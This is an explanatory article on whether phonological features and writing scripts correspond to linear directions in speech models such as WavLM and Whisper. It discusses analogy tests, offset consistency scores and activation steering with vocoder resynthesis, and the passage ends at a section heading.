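# Sounds and scripts as linear directions in neural speech models

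## Speech models, speech sounds and the idea of a linear direction

Neural speech models transcribe speech, translate it and help to synthesise it. They process recorded sound in successive layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each activation is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, often about a thousand. A direction in that space is a fixed set of amounts by which to raise or lower the entries. Research, most of it published in 2026, examines whether properties below the level of the word correspond to such directions.

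One example is the pair of consonants [p] and [b], which both begin with closed lips but differ in voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, took a model's activation for [d], subtracted its activation for [t], added the difference to the activation for [p], and arrived close to the activation for [b]. The other example comes from writing. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, normally transcribes the Italian greeting *buongiorno* in Latin letters. Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, added a vector to Whisper's activations while it ran, and the word came out in Cyrillic. Neither group retrained the speech model.

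### Two kinds of speech model

The voicing result concerns self-supervised speech models, which learn from audio without transcripts. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and widely used one. Its first part consists of seven convolutional blocks, which slide short filters along the raw waveform. For audio sampled 16,000 times a second, these blocks produce one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from a 25-millisecond window called a frame. The second part is a transformer, a stack of layers in which each frame's vector can draw on those of all the other frames. In the larger version, the transformer has 24 layers and each vector has 1,024 entries. After a few layers, the activation for a frame also depends on the audio before and after it.

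Training masks about half of the frames, in runs that average 299 milliseconds, and the network must pick the true content of each masked frame from a set that also holds 100 distractors from the same recording. The task uses no letters, phones or words. HuBERT and WavLM, the other two models that Choi and colleagues studied, also learn from unlabelled audio, so if such a model has a direction for voicing, it learned that direction from sound alone.

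In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. The first of Whisper's two halves, the encoder, takes a spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers halve that rate, so Whisper too produces one vector, or frame, per 20 milliseconds. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, which gives 3,000 spectrogram columns and 1,500 frames (*DiCoW*, 2025).

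The decoder is a language model that writes the transcript one token at a time, basing each token on the encoder's output and the tokens already written. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word. *Transfer Learning from Whisper for Microscopic Intelligibility Prediction* (2024) gives the example of *enjoyed*, which splits into *enjoy* and *ed*. Special tokens before the text specify the language and whether to transcribe or translate, but not the script. Radford and colleagues also trained on transcripts without significant standardisation, so a language that people write in two alphabets could appear in both. For such a language, something other than the special tokens must determine which alphabet the decoder uses.

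"Subword" therefore means different things in the two lines of work. In a self-supervised encoder, the units below the word are frames and the speech sounds made up of several frames. In Whisper's decoder, they are text tokens, which have no fixed duration. Choi and colleagues average all the frames in a sound to get one vector per sound. Shim and colleagues average over every token of a transcript, which makes sense for a property that normally holds throughout.

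### Phones and their features

Linguists call a single speech sound a phone and write it in square brackets. They group phones by phonological features, which are properties of how a speaker makes the sound, such as voicing, nasality (air escaping through the nose) and the height of the tongue in a vowel. To represent these features in a form a computer can subtract, Choi and colleagues used PanPhon, which maps phonetic symbols to 21 features. Each feature takes the value + (present), − (absent) or 0 (not applicable). For example, the consonant [b] is + for voice, − for nasal and 0 for tense.

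The consonants [b], [p], [d] and [t] will serve as the running example. To make each one, the speaker blocks the flow of air completely and then releases it. The speaker uses the lips for [b] and [p] (labial) and the tip of the tongue behind the upper teeth for [d] and [t] (coronal).

| Phone | Voice | Labial | Coronal | Nasal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [b] | + | + | − | − |
| [p] | − | + | − | − |
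| [d] | + | − | + | − |
| [t] | − | − | + | − |

If + counts as 1 and − as −1, subtracting the row for [p] from the row for [b] leaves a difference only in the voice column, and subtracting [t] from [d] leaves the same difference. The coding alone therefore implies that [b] is to [p] as [d] is to [t]. It also implies that [b] is to [d] as [p] is to [t], since both pairs differ in the same way in where the speaker blocks the air. Whether a model's activations obey the same equations has to be tested. Choi and colleagues report that most of the analogies they tried on English pass their test in the best layers of HuBERT and WavLM.

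PanPhon is one of several feature systems, and Choi and colleagues tried no other. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot firmly say whether a vector corresponds to a phonological feature in the linguist's sense or only to a consistent phonetic difference between two sets of sounds. PanPhon's coding is also coarser than speech, with no value for the half-voiced consonants that speakers produce.

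### Script and spelling

A script is a set of written characters, such as Cyrillic or Latin. An orthography is a script together with the rules for spelling a language in it. Shim and colleagues at one point write "orthography (script)" as if the terms meant the same thing, but their experiments concern the choice of characters.

Their Italian output shows the difference. A standard conversion tool that works letter by letter turns *specifico* into специфицо, with the Cyrillic letter ц for each *c*. Whisper with the added vector wrote специфико, with к for the second *c*, which matches the Italian pronunciation. The fit with pronunciation is not perfect, because the first *c*, which sounds like English *ch*, still came out as ц, where a Russian would probably write ч. The vector made Whisper write in Cyrillic, with letters that mostly followed the sound rather than the Italian spelling. These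 experiments did not look for a separate direction for spelling rules, such as one that would turn *colour* into *color*.

### What "linear" can mean

This arithmetic is modelled on earlier work with text. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the vectors a network had learned for words, *king* − *man* + *woman* gives a vector near that of *queen*. Researchers turned this into a test. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they compute b − a + c and pick the word whose vector points most nearly the same way as the result, as measured by cosine similarity. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one well-known set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on early analogy questions but below 30% on a larger collection. A few successful examples are therefore weak evidence. Choi and colleagues, who take *king* and *queen* as their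 model, acknowledge that the analogy test is fragile and use a different one.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent properties as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three ways people had interpreted it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

- **Difference** (Park and colleagues call it "subspace"). Pairs that differ only in the property differ by vectors along one common line. For voicing, [b] − [p] and [d] − [t] should be parallel.
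- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the property off an activation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold.
- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector changes the property and leaves other properties alone.

The speech studies mostly start from one calculation, the difference of means. Take the average activation of the cases that have the property and subtract the average of the cases that lack it:

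$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in \text{with}} r_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j \in \text{without}} r_j$$

Here each $r$ is an activation, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of cases in the two groups. Choi and colleagues compute a phonological vector by averaging the activations for all phones marked + for a feature and subtracting the average for all phones marked −. They leave out phones marked 0 and compute separate vectors for vowels and consonants. For a script vector, the two groups are the activations that Whisper's decoder produces while writing each of two scripts. Steering means multiplying $v$ by a number, called the steering strength, and adding the result to an activation.

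Suppose activations had two entries instead of a thousand, with [p] at (1, 4), [b] at (4, 5), [t] at (2, 1) and [d] at (5, 3). The voiced pair averages (4.5, 4) and the voiceless pair (1.5, 2.5), so the voicing vector is

$$v = (4.5,\ 4) - (1.5,\ 2.5) = (3,\ 1.5).$$

Adding $v$ to [p] gives (4, 5.5), which is half a unit from [b] and far from the other three sounds. At a steering strength of 0.5, the result is (2.5, 4.75), about halfway between [p] and [b]. The same vector also works as a probe. Multiplying each activation by $v$ entry by entry and adding the products gives 9 for [p], 7.5 for [t], and 19.5 for both [b] and [d], so a threshold of 14 separates voiced from voiceless sounds.

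The order of subtraction decides which way the vector points. In their printed formula, Shim and colleagues subtract the target script's mean from the source script's mean, then add the result. Taken literally, this would push Whisper away from the script they wanted, so the printed order is presumably a slip.

### Why one sense does not give the others

In the toy example a single vector serves three purposes, but only because of where the points are placed. If [b] moves to (4, 10) and [d] to (5, −2), the averages do not change, so $v$ is still (3, 1.5). It still works as a probe, since the voiced phones score 27 and 12 and the voiceless ones 9 and 7.5. But [b] − [p] is now (3, 6) and [d] − [t] is (3, −3), so the pairs no longer share a difference, and adding $v$ to [p] gives a point nearer to [p] than to [b]. Pairs can also share a difference when no probe can read voicing. If [p], [b],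 [t] and [d] lie on a line at 0, 1, 1 and 2, both pairs differ by 1, but [b] and [t] are at the same point, so no probe can tell them apart.

Even when a shared difference and a good probe both exist, the difference vector may not work as a probe. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a difference vector and a set of probe weights are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose we stretch the second coordinate of the original four points tenfold. A network whose next layer undid the stretch would compute the same outputs. The voicing vector becomes (3, 15), and adding it to [p] still gives a point close to [b]. But it now fails as a probe, because voiceless [p] scores 603 and voiced [d] only 465. The weights that keep the old scores are (3, 0.15), with the second weight divided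 by ten rather than multiplied. In general, if a matrix $A$ transforms the activations, differences transform by $A$ and probe weights by the inverse transpose of $A$. To convert one into the other, a researcher must assume an inner product, a way to measure lengths and angles, which the hypothesis does not specify. Shim and colleagues use the script vector directly as a probe, and it separates scripts in every decoder layer. The existence of a script vector did not guarantee this result, which depends on the coordinates Whisper happens to use for its activations.

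Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model forms a linear representation from the claim that it uses one, and a probe can support only the first. A probe may also detect a feature that is merely correlated with its intended target. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to respond to maleness. Similarly, a probe for Cyrillic could learn to respond to features of news broadcasts if most of the Cyrillic transcripts in its training data came from them. Successful steering does not establish how a model ordinarily works either, since a strong enough intervention might change the output through a mechanism that normal activations never trigger.

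The two opening examples differ in whether they show that the speech model itself uses the direction. Adding the script vector to Whisper's activations affects its later layers and its choice of tokens. Choi and colleagues instead take the altered activations out of the speech model and turn them into audio with a vocoder, a separate network they trained to do this. A change in the audio shows what the vocoder can recover from a shifted activation, but leaves open whether the speech model uses the voicing direction.

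Park and colleagues proved that the three senses can coincide in a language model that scores each possible next word by multiplying a vector for the context with a vector for the word. Differences between word vectors, such as *queen* − *king*, yield probes, and differences between suitably matched contexts yield steering vectors. An inner product that makes independently variable properties perpendicular converts the probes into the steering vectors. In LLaMA-2, a text model, they found directions for 26 of the 27 concepts they tested. The proofs cover only the last layer, where the model scores words, and Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to later work. Shim and colleagues add their vectors in all of Whisper's decoder layers at once, and Choi and colleagues study encoders that don't output words. The theorems apply to neither study, so each sense has to be tested by its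 own experiment.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every property a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some do. Counterexamples in text models have refuted the strong form. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any property found not to be linear can be treated as an exception. They therefore recommend that each claim name the model, layer, property and data. For example, an experiment could refute "voicing is linear in the final layer of WavLM, for the consonants in TIMIT" (a corpus of 630 English speakers) much more easily than "speech models encode features linearly".

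## Testing whether phonological features are shared directions

In the "difference" sense, a voicing direction exists only if the vectors from voiceless sounds to their voiced partners are all parallel. Choi and colleagues tested this idea for 19 of PanPhon's 21 features, using recordings of English and 95 other languages. Their main test checks analogies, such as whether [p] + [d] − [t] lands near [b]. An analogy can succeed without parallel differences, so a high success rate does not establish that the differences are parallel.

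### Building the analogies

Each analogy needs a quadruplet of phones. Choi and colleagues went through every possible quadruplet in a dataset and kept those in which the first phone differs from the second exactly as the third differs from the fourth. The running example of [b], [p], [d] and [t] qualifies. The phones in a pair may also differ in several features at once. For example, [m] differs from [p] in both voicing and nasality, and [n] differs from [t] in the same way.

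To compare phones, they coded each feature as two binary entries, one for + and one for −, and set both to zero where the feature does not apply. A single entry running from −1 to 1 would make a change from − to 0 look the same as a change from 0 to +.

The English quadruplets come from the test portion of TIMIT. The others come from VoxAngeles, a set of recordings from the UCLA Phonetics Archive with the start and end of each phone marked. It covers 95 languages from 21 families and excludes English. Choi and colleagues dropped phones that PanPhon lacks or that occur fewer than 50 times, which left 43 of 47 phones in TIMIT but only 57 of 567 in VoxAngeles. The remaining phones gave 236 quadruplets for TIMIT and 468 for VoxAngeles. These totals count each set of four phones four times, once with each phone as the target, so there are 59 and 117 distinct sets. The TIMIT quadruplets involve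 16 features and the VoxAngeles quadruplets 18, for a total of 19 distinct features.

Choi and colleagues averaged each phone's frames after the speech model had processed the whole utterance. Each recording of [b] therefore has its own vector, which also depends on the speaker and the neighbouring sounds. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, prefer to use only the middle frame because the vector arithmetic holds more reliably there.

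### When an analogy counts as a success

For the target [b], the test measures the cosine similarity between a recording of [b] and the sum [p] + [d] − [t], averaged over many random choices of recordings. The same sum can be written as [d] + ([p] − [t]), so it also tests the analogy for place of articulation, which is where the speaker blocks the air.

Choi and colleagues compare this average with two baselines. The same-phone baseline is the average similarity between two recordings of [b], and the different-phone baseline is the average similarity between [b] and a randomly chosen other phone. The analogy succeeds if

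$$\overline{\cos}(r_b, r_{\text{other}}) \;<\; \overline{\cos}(r_b,\; r_p + r_d - r_t) \;<\; \overline{\cos}(r_b, r'_b),$$

where $r'_b$ is a second recording of [b]. They estimated each average from 1,000 random draws, repeated this ten times to get a 99% confidence interval, and required the intervals not to overlap. The success rate is the share of quadruplets that pass.

The upper limit is usually easy to satisfy. The sum combines three recordings, each with its own speaker and context, so it will normally match [b] less well than another [b] does. Passing the test therefore depends mostly on the lower limit, which is not very demanding either. Even with nothing added to it, [p] resembles [b] more than many randomly chosen phones do, such as vowels or [s].

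### Results in English and other languages

Choi and colleagues ran the test on three self-supervised models and on two standard descriptions of sound that involve no learning, the mel spectrogram and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The mel spectrogram is also Whisper's input. MFCCs summarise the overall shape of the spectrum in fewer numbers.

| Representation | Success rate, TIMIT | Success rate, VoxAngeles |
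|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

The TIMIT figures for HuBERT and WavLM come from the last layer, and the figure for wav2vec 2.0 comes from a middle layer. In each case this was the layer with the highest success rate.

All three models learned from English audio only, but 316 of the 468 VoxAngeles quadruplets (68%) contain at least one phone that is missing from TIMIT. If a model had only learned a separate position for each English phone, analogies with foreign phones should fail. WavLM succeeds on 93% of all quadruplets, so even if it passed all 152 with only familiar phones, it must also have passed about nine in ten of the others. The same calculation for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 gives minimums of only 18% and 9%, so their analogies may hold mainly among familiar phones.

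A phone missing from TIMIT's labels may still occur in English. Choi and colleagues give *apply* as a word with an aspirated [pʰ], a [p] followed by a puff of air, but TIMIT's labels do not mark aspiration. Aspirated stops in VoxAngeles can therefore count as unseen even though the models' training audio contained many of them.

HuBERT's success rate halves on VoxAngeles while WavLM's does not change, and Choi and colleagues say that their results cannot isolate the cause. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 learned from audiobooks. WavLM's training added spontaneous speech and a noise-removal task, either of which could help with archive recordings.

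### Layers, context and fine-tuning

WavLM's success rate is highest in the last of its 24 transformer layers, after two smaller peaks, one within the first ten layers and one within the next ten. Vowels account for the first of these smaller peaks in both datasets. Consonants contribute to both smaller peaks in TIMIT but only to the second in VoxAngeles.

Choi and colleagues suggest that consonants need more context than vowels. The cues to a vowel lie mostly within the vowel, but the cues to [pʰ] in *apply* include changes at the end of the preceding vowel and a partly voiceless [l] afterwards. Deeper layers tend to draw more on the surrounding speech, so consonant analogies would emerge in later layers. They found no comparable pattern when they grouped the quadruplets by individual feature or by how many features differ.

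To test the role of context, they cut each phone out of the recording before running the model on it, so that neighbouring sounds could not contribute. The self-supervised models' success rates fell. This fits their explanation, but a clip of a single phone is also very unlike the models' training audio, which could lower the scores on its own.

Choi and colleagues also examined two models trained with phone labels, Wav2vec2Phoneme and MultIPA. Both are phone recognisers fine-tuned from XLSR-53, a self-supervised model that learned from 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages. Both had higher success rates on TIMIT than XLSR-53 in nearly every layer, so learning to transcribe phones seems to strengthen the analogies even though the training task does not involve them. The gains were largest in the deeper layers for Wav2vec2Phoneme and in earlier layers for MultIPA. Choi and colleagues think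 this may be because MultIPA's fine-tuning covered only seven languages, which would put less pressure on it to learn general categories, but this is a guess because they compared only two models.

### Unlearned features can pass too

By contrast, when Choi and colleagues computed MFCCs from a clip of each phone instead of from the whole utterance, the success rate rose from 19% to 67% on TIMIT and from 19% to 50% on VoxAngeles. MFCCs, which come from a fixed formula, thus outscored wav2vec 2.0 on both datasets and HuBERT on VoxAngeles. Choi and colleagues call the figures "surprisingly high" and suspect that they result from loudness normalisation, which adjusts each phone separately when the audio is cut into clips.

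Some of the vector arithmetic may already hold in the sound itself. Vocal fold vibration adds low-frequency energy to both [b] and [d], so spectral features could contain a rough voicing direction even without a trained network.

Choi and colleagues give two reasons to prefer WavLM's activations anyway. First, the cosines between MFCCs are all close to 1, so the analogies pass by much smaller margins than in WavLM's last layer. Second, MFCC-based vectors have little effect when a vocoder turns the altered features back into audio.

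The crowding exposes a weakness in the measure. Adding the same large vector to every activation moves all the cosines towards 1 and can change the success rate, even though differences such as [b] − [p] stay the same. The late layers of wav2vec 2.0 show the same crowding, and Choi and colleagues attribute the low success rates in those layers to it.

### How an analogy can succeed without a shared direction

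The test can also give credit for a direction that does not exist. The following example is invented and does not come from Choi and colleagues. Give each of the four phones a single vector of length 1, so that the cosine between two phones is their dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add the products). Suppose each voiced phone is close to its voiceless partner, with $b \cdot p = d \cdot t = 0.8$, and all the other products are 0.3. Then

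$$(b - p)\cdot(d - t) = 0.3 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.$$

The two voicing differences are at right angles, so the pairs have no voicing direction in common. But the dot product of $b$ with $p + d - t$ is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the squared length of $p + d - t$ is 3 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 1.6 = 1.4. The similarity is therefore

$$\cos(b,\; p + d - t) = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{1.4}} \approx 0.68.$$

The different-phone baseline is the mean of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, or about 0.47, and the same-phone baseline is 1. The analogy passes by a wide margin. By symmetry, it also passes with each of the other three phones as the target, so the success rate is 100%.

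Adding $d - t$ to [p] lowers its similarity to [b] from 0.8 to 0.68. Adding $t - d$, which should make [p] less voiced, also gives 0.68.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, analysed this problem in word vectors. Writing $o$ for $d - t$, their decomposition becomes

$$b \cdot (p + o) = b \cdot p \;+\; o \cdot (b - p) \;+\; o \cdot p.$$

Only the middle term measures whether the two differences are parallel. In the example the three terms are 0.8, 0 and 0, so the whole score comes from the closeness of [b] and [p]. Fournier and colleagues computed the terms for word2vec, a set of word vectors, on 40 kinds of relation. The closeness of the two words in a pair contributed the most to the score.

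The problem is worse because the same sum tests two analogies. In the example, the differences in place of articulation, $b - d$ and $p - t$, have a cosine of about 0.71, so the analogy for place roughly holds. The analogy for voicing does not hold at all, but the quadruplet still counts as a success for both.

WavLM's activations may not resemble this example, and closeness does not guarantee a pass, since mel spectrograms scored 0%. But a 92% success rate is not enough to show that voicing has a shared direction.

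### Comparing the differences themselves

Fournier and colleagues' solution is to compare the differences, or offsets, directly. Averaging the cosines between offsets isn't enough, because if all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, the offset from France to Beijing is also roughly parallel to the offset from China to Paris. In the word2vec vectors, offsets for relations based on general knowledge, such as country and capital, had an average cosine of 0.198, and randomly re-pairing the words still gave 0.170.

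The pairing consistency score compares true word pairs with shuffled ones. For each relation, it computes the offset between the two words in each pair, then the cosine between every two offsets. It then repeats this with the second words shuffled. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 1 means the true offsets are always more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 0.5 means the pairing makes no difference. word2vec scored 0.851 on grammatical endings but only 0.559 on general knowledge.

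Choi and colleagues ran this test as a secondary analysis, using the average vector for each phone and grouping pairs with the same feature difference. The self-supervised models again did better than the spectral features, and deeper layers generally scored above the convolutional output. Phones missing from English scored lower than English phones but still showed some consistency. These results support a shared direction better than the success rates do, because they do not depend on [b] being close to [p].

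The pattern across layers is different, though. The three models have similar score curves, which usually peak in the middle layers and lack the last-layer jump that HuBERT and WavLM showed on analogies. Choi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. It affects their later synthesis experiments, for which they chose WavLM's last layer because of its success rate, since the voicing differences may be more consistent several layers earlier.

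The offset test also discards most of the data, leaving only 36 of the 236 quadruplets from TIMIT and 112 of the 468 from VoxAngeles. So few remain because a language has far fewer pairs of phones that differ in a given feature than pairs of words that share a given relation. Choi and colleagues used analogies as their main test because the remaining quadruplets were too few to compare vowels with consonants.

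Small groups also inflate the score. The two pairs in the invented example would score a perfect 1, because the only way to shuffle them gives $b - t$ and $d - p$, whose cosine of −0.71 is lower than the true cosine of 0. If we extend the example to more places of articulation with the same dot products, the voicing differences remain at right angles to one another and the score falls towards 0.5. It is about 0.63 with eight pairs, the number of voiced and voiceless pairs among English stops, fricatives and affricates, and about 0.52 with 50 pairs, as in the word relations. A phonological score somewhat above 0.5 is therefore weaker evidence than the same score for words.

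Another measurement shows more directly how much the pairs have in common. Choi and colleagues computed each phonological vector from all the phones in TIMIT, then again from just one phone with the feature and one without it. The cosine between the two versions was typically around 0.5, which means a quarter of the single-pair vector's squared length lies along the shared vector. Unrelated directions in a space with a thousand dimensions would normally have a cosine near 0, so the pairs do share something. Recording noise is unlikely to explain the remaining difference, since most phones have hundreds of recordings. Many pairs also differ in features other than the intended one, which Choi and colleagues think accounts for much of it. A single pair such as [d] − [t] is thus a rough estimate of the voicing vector, and averaging over many phones gives a better one.

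### Earlier analogies between sounds

An offset test for speech sounds predates these models. In *Learning weakly supervised multimodal phoneme embeddings*, Chaabouni, Dunbar and colleagues (2017) trained networks on French speech and video of the speakers' lips, telling them only whether two recordings contained the same word. They subtracted the embeddings of phones that differ in one feature, such as [d] − [t] and [z] − [s], and measured whether differences for the same feature were more parallel to each other than to differences for other features. Networks that received both sound and video gave the most parallel differences on average. Video helped most with features that are visible on the lips, such as rounding.

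Similar analogies can emerge without any audio. In *Sound Analogies with Phoneme Embeddings*, Silfverberg, Mao and Hulden (2018) learned vectors for the sounds of Finnish, Turkish and Spanish from written words, whose spelling is close to pronunciation or easy to adjust. The 15 strongest analogies from their best network, which learned to inflect Finnish words, were wrong by an average of 2.3 out of 22 features, significantly better than random but far from exact. They also describe an earlier study of English by Dunbar and colleagues, which looked for matching offsets between sounds that differ in a single feature and had negative results.

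A speech model that predicts masked audio from its surroundings can also learn which sounds tend to occur together. A voicing direction in WavLM could therefore reflect these patterns as well as what voicing sounds like.

In *Hierarchical Phone Recognition with Compositional Phonetics*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) built a speech recogniser that computes each phone's vector by adding up one vector per feature. They found that [k] − [g] matches [p] − [b] in these vectors. The design guarantees this match because each pair differs only in voicing, so the vectors for all other features cancel. The result therefore provides little evidence about what a network learns without being given the features, which is the case Choi and colleagues studied.

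### Directions for word endings

Some directions in speech models are shared across sounds with different phonological features. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, tested analogies such as *shirt* is to *shirts* as *cheese* is to *cheeses* in a 12-layer version of wav2vec 2.0. They averaged the activations over each word, computed *shirts* − *shirt* + *cheese*, and ranked 334,008 recorded words by their similarity to the result. In layer 8, one of the two best layers, the correct plural had an average rank of 6.7, where 0 is best and chance is 94,306.

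The English plural ending has three pronunciations: [s] in *cats*, [z] in *dogs* and [ɪz] in *dishes*. In wav2vec 2.0's activations, analogies often worked less well when the words' endings were pronounced differently. Gauthier and colleagues then trained a linear map that brings recordings of the same word together and moves different words apart. After this mapping, roughly the same shift worked for all three pronunciations, as well as for verb forms such as *gives* and accidental pairs such as *beside* and *besides*. This direction seems to follow the English rule for which ending comes after which sound. It does not correspond to adding one particular phone, since [s] and [z] differ in voicing. Starting from *bay*, the shift led to *bays* much more often than to *base*, which has [s] where the rule requires [z].

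The comparison with chance has the same weakness as the different-phone baseline. It uses offsets between randomly chosen words, which are usually much further apart than a singular and its plural, so *cheeses* could still rank highly just because it is close to *cheese*. The choice between *bays* and *base* is a better control, because both words begin with *bay*. Gauthier and colleagues also warn that they tested only for a fixed shift. If the words are related in some other way, their method could falsely detect sensitivity to pronunciation or miss it.

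## Changing a sound by scaling its vector

In their second experiment, Choi and colleagues moved activations along phonological vectors, turned the results back into audio and measured the sound. This tested whether moving along a direction changes the sound a listener would hear, which a cosine between activations can't show. They also varied the steering strength to test whether a voicing vector, for example, makes a consonant gradually more voiced.

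### From vector to audio

The procedure has five steps.

1. Compute a phonological vector from one set of recordings.
2. Run WavLM on a recording from outside that set and keep the activations of its last layer.
3. Choose one phone in the recording and add the vector, multiplied by a steering strength λ, to each of the phone's frames.
4. Turn the activations for the whole recording into audio with a vocoder.
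5. Measure the chosen phone in the new audio and compare it with the original.

The phonological vector $v$ is again the difference in means between phones with and without the feature. Choi and colleagues added vowel vectors only to vowels and consonant vectors only to consonants, because vowel and consonant analogies had behaved differently across WavLM's layers. The separation also helps because nearly all vowels are voiced, so a voicing vector computed from all phones would point largely from consonants towards vowels.

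If $R_t$ is the activation for frame $t$, and the chosen phone runs from frame $t_s$ up to frame $t_e$, the edited activations are

$$\tilde{R}_t = \begin{cases} R_t + \lambda v & \text{if } t_s \le t < t_e \\ R_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A strength of 1 moves the phone by the full gap between the two group averages, and a negative strength moves it the opposite way. For each vector, Choi and colleagues edited 3,000 utterances, choosing a random phone in each and a random strength between −5 and 5. Only a fifth of that range lies between −1 and 1, so about 2,400 of the edits moved the phone further than the gap between the averages, and the results mostly reflect these large shifts.

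For English, Choi and colleagues computed the vectors from the training portion of TIMIT, then edited utterances from the test portion. For VoxAngeles, they computed the vectors from a random subset of the languages, then edited recordings of the others.

The researchers based the vocoder on an existing design called Vocos, partly because it works well on inputs unlike its training data. They trained one version on 585 hours of English read speech and another on about 1,300 hours of speech in 102 languages. Their online *Phonological Vector-based Speech Editing Demo* lets visitors apply the same kind of edit to recordings they upload and choose the time window, feature and strength.

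### Measuring a feature in the sound

Choi and colleagues chose eight features that phoneticians can link to a measurable property of the sound. The four vowel features depend on formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, numbered from lowest to highest. The first formant (F1) has a lower frequency in high vowels such as [i] than in low vowels such as [æ]. The second formant (F2) falls when the tongue moves back or the lips are rounded.

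The consonant features use three other measures. The bandwidth of F1 is the width of the frequency range around it that contains significant energy, and Choi and colleagues use it for nasality. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regularly repeating part of a sound with its noise. It is high in sonorants, such as [m] and [l], in which the vocal folds vibrate and the air flows without turbulence. The spectral centre of gravity is the average frequency of a sound, with each frequency weighted by its amplitude:

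$$\text{COG} = \frac{\sum_f f \, A(f)}{\sum_f A(f)}.$$

Strident consonants such as [s] have strong noise at high frequencies, which raises the centre of gravity. Voicing adds energy at low frequencies, which lowers it.

Some of these links are closer than others. *Phonet Merkmale Ladefoged*, a table of the phonetician Peter Ladefoged's features, defines vowel height as the inverse of F1, so F1 measures height almost by definition. The same table defines rounding by the distance between the corners of the lips. F2 is only an indirect sign of that distance, and a lower F2 could equally mean the tongue has moved back. The centre of gravity is similarly ambiguous. If a consonant has all its energy at 6,000 Hz, adding equally strong voicing at 200 Hz lowers its centre of gravity to 3,100 Hz, but so does moving the noise down to 3,100 Hz.

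Choi and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to relate the strength of an edit, λ, to the sound. It ranks the edits by λ and by the change in the measure, then compares the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the measure always rises with λ, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if it does neither consistently.

Choi and colleagues show the correlations in a figure. The values in the last column below come from an unsigned online summary that shares the paper's title, *[b] = [d] − [t] + [p]*. The summary wrongly says that the paper tested no multilingual model, so these values are provisional.

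| Feature | Tested on | Measure | Expected sign | Rank correlation, TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Vowels | F1 | − | −0.80 |
| Low | Vowels | F1 | + | 0.91 |
| Back | Vowels | F2 | − | −0.76 |
| Round | Vowels | F2 | − | −0.83 |
| Nasal | Consonants | F1 bandwidth | − | −0.44 |
| Sonorant | Consonants | Harmonics-to-noise ratio | + | 0.65 |
| Strident | Consonants | Centre of gravity | + | 0.82 |
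| Voice | Consonants | Centre of gravity | − | −0.72 |

All eight correlations have the sign that Choi and colleagues expected, and they found nearly identical trends in VoxAngeles with the multilingual vocoder.

The match is doubtful for nasality, which also has the weakest correlation. Choi and colleagues explain in their appendix that the nasal cavity damps the sound and widens the bandwidth of F1. More nasality should then mean a larger bandwidth and a positive correlation, but their table of predictions has a minus sign. The work they cite for the link is about nasalised vowels, whereas they applied the nasal vector to consonants. The minus sign may be right for consonants, because a stop such as [b] has no clear first resonance and a nasal hum would give it a narrower one. But the paper doesn't make that argument, so the nasal correlation is weak evidence that the vector controls nasality.

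### A steady change need not be a linear one

Spearman's correlation is 1 for any measure that always rises as λ increases, whether it rises in a straight line, levels off or climbs sharply at the end, so Choi and colleagues describe the acoustic changes as monotonic but not necessarily linear. The edit itself is linear, because adding λ$v$ moves an activation in a straight line whatever $v$ is.

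The curves level off in three cases. Adding more of the sonorant vector has little effect on consonants that are already sonorant, because, according to Choi and colleagues, such sounds cannot easily become more sonorant. They report similar saturation for consonants that are already voiced and for consonants that are not strident. For non-strident consonants, the curve presumably levels off at negative strengths, since a sound like [b] has no strident noise to remove.

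Choi and colleagues also conclude that WavLM represents features as continuous scales, not only as two categories. They relate this to phonological theories in which a feature can have more than two values. For instance, Ladefoged's table gives the Danish vowels [i], [e], [ɛ] and [æ] heights of 95, 65, 50 and 10, while PanPhon describes them with only two binary features, high and low.

The gradual changes in the audio support this conclusion only in part. A vocoder is a continuous function, so a small enough change in its input produces a small change in its output. The plots also combine thousands of phones, and the average would change smoothly even if each consonant switched abruptly from voiceless to voiced, as long as different consonants switched at different strengths between −2 and 2.

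Halving the voicing vector produces an activation between voiceless and voiced whether or not WavLM ever puts a real sound there. To show that the model itself represents voicing on a scale, researchers would have to record consonants that speakers half-voiced and check that their activations fall in between.

### What happens to [i] and [b]

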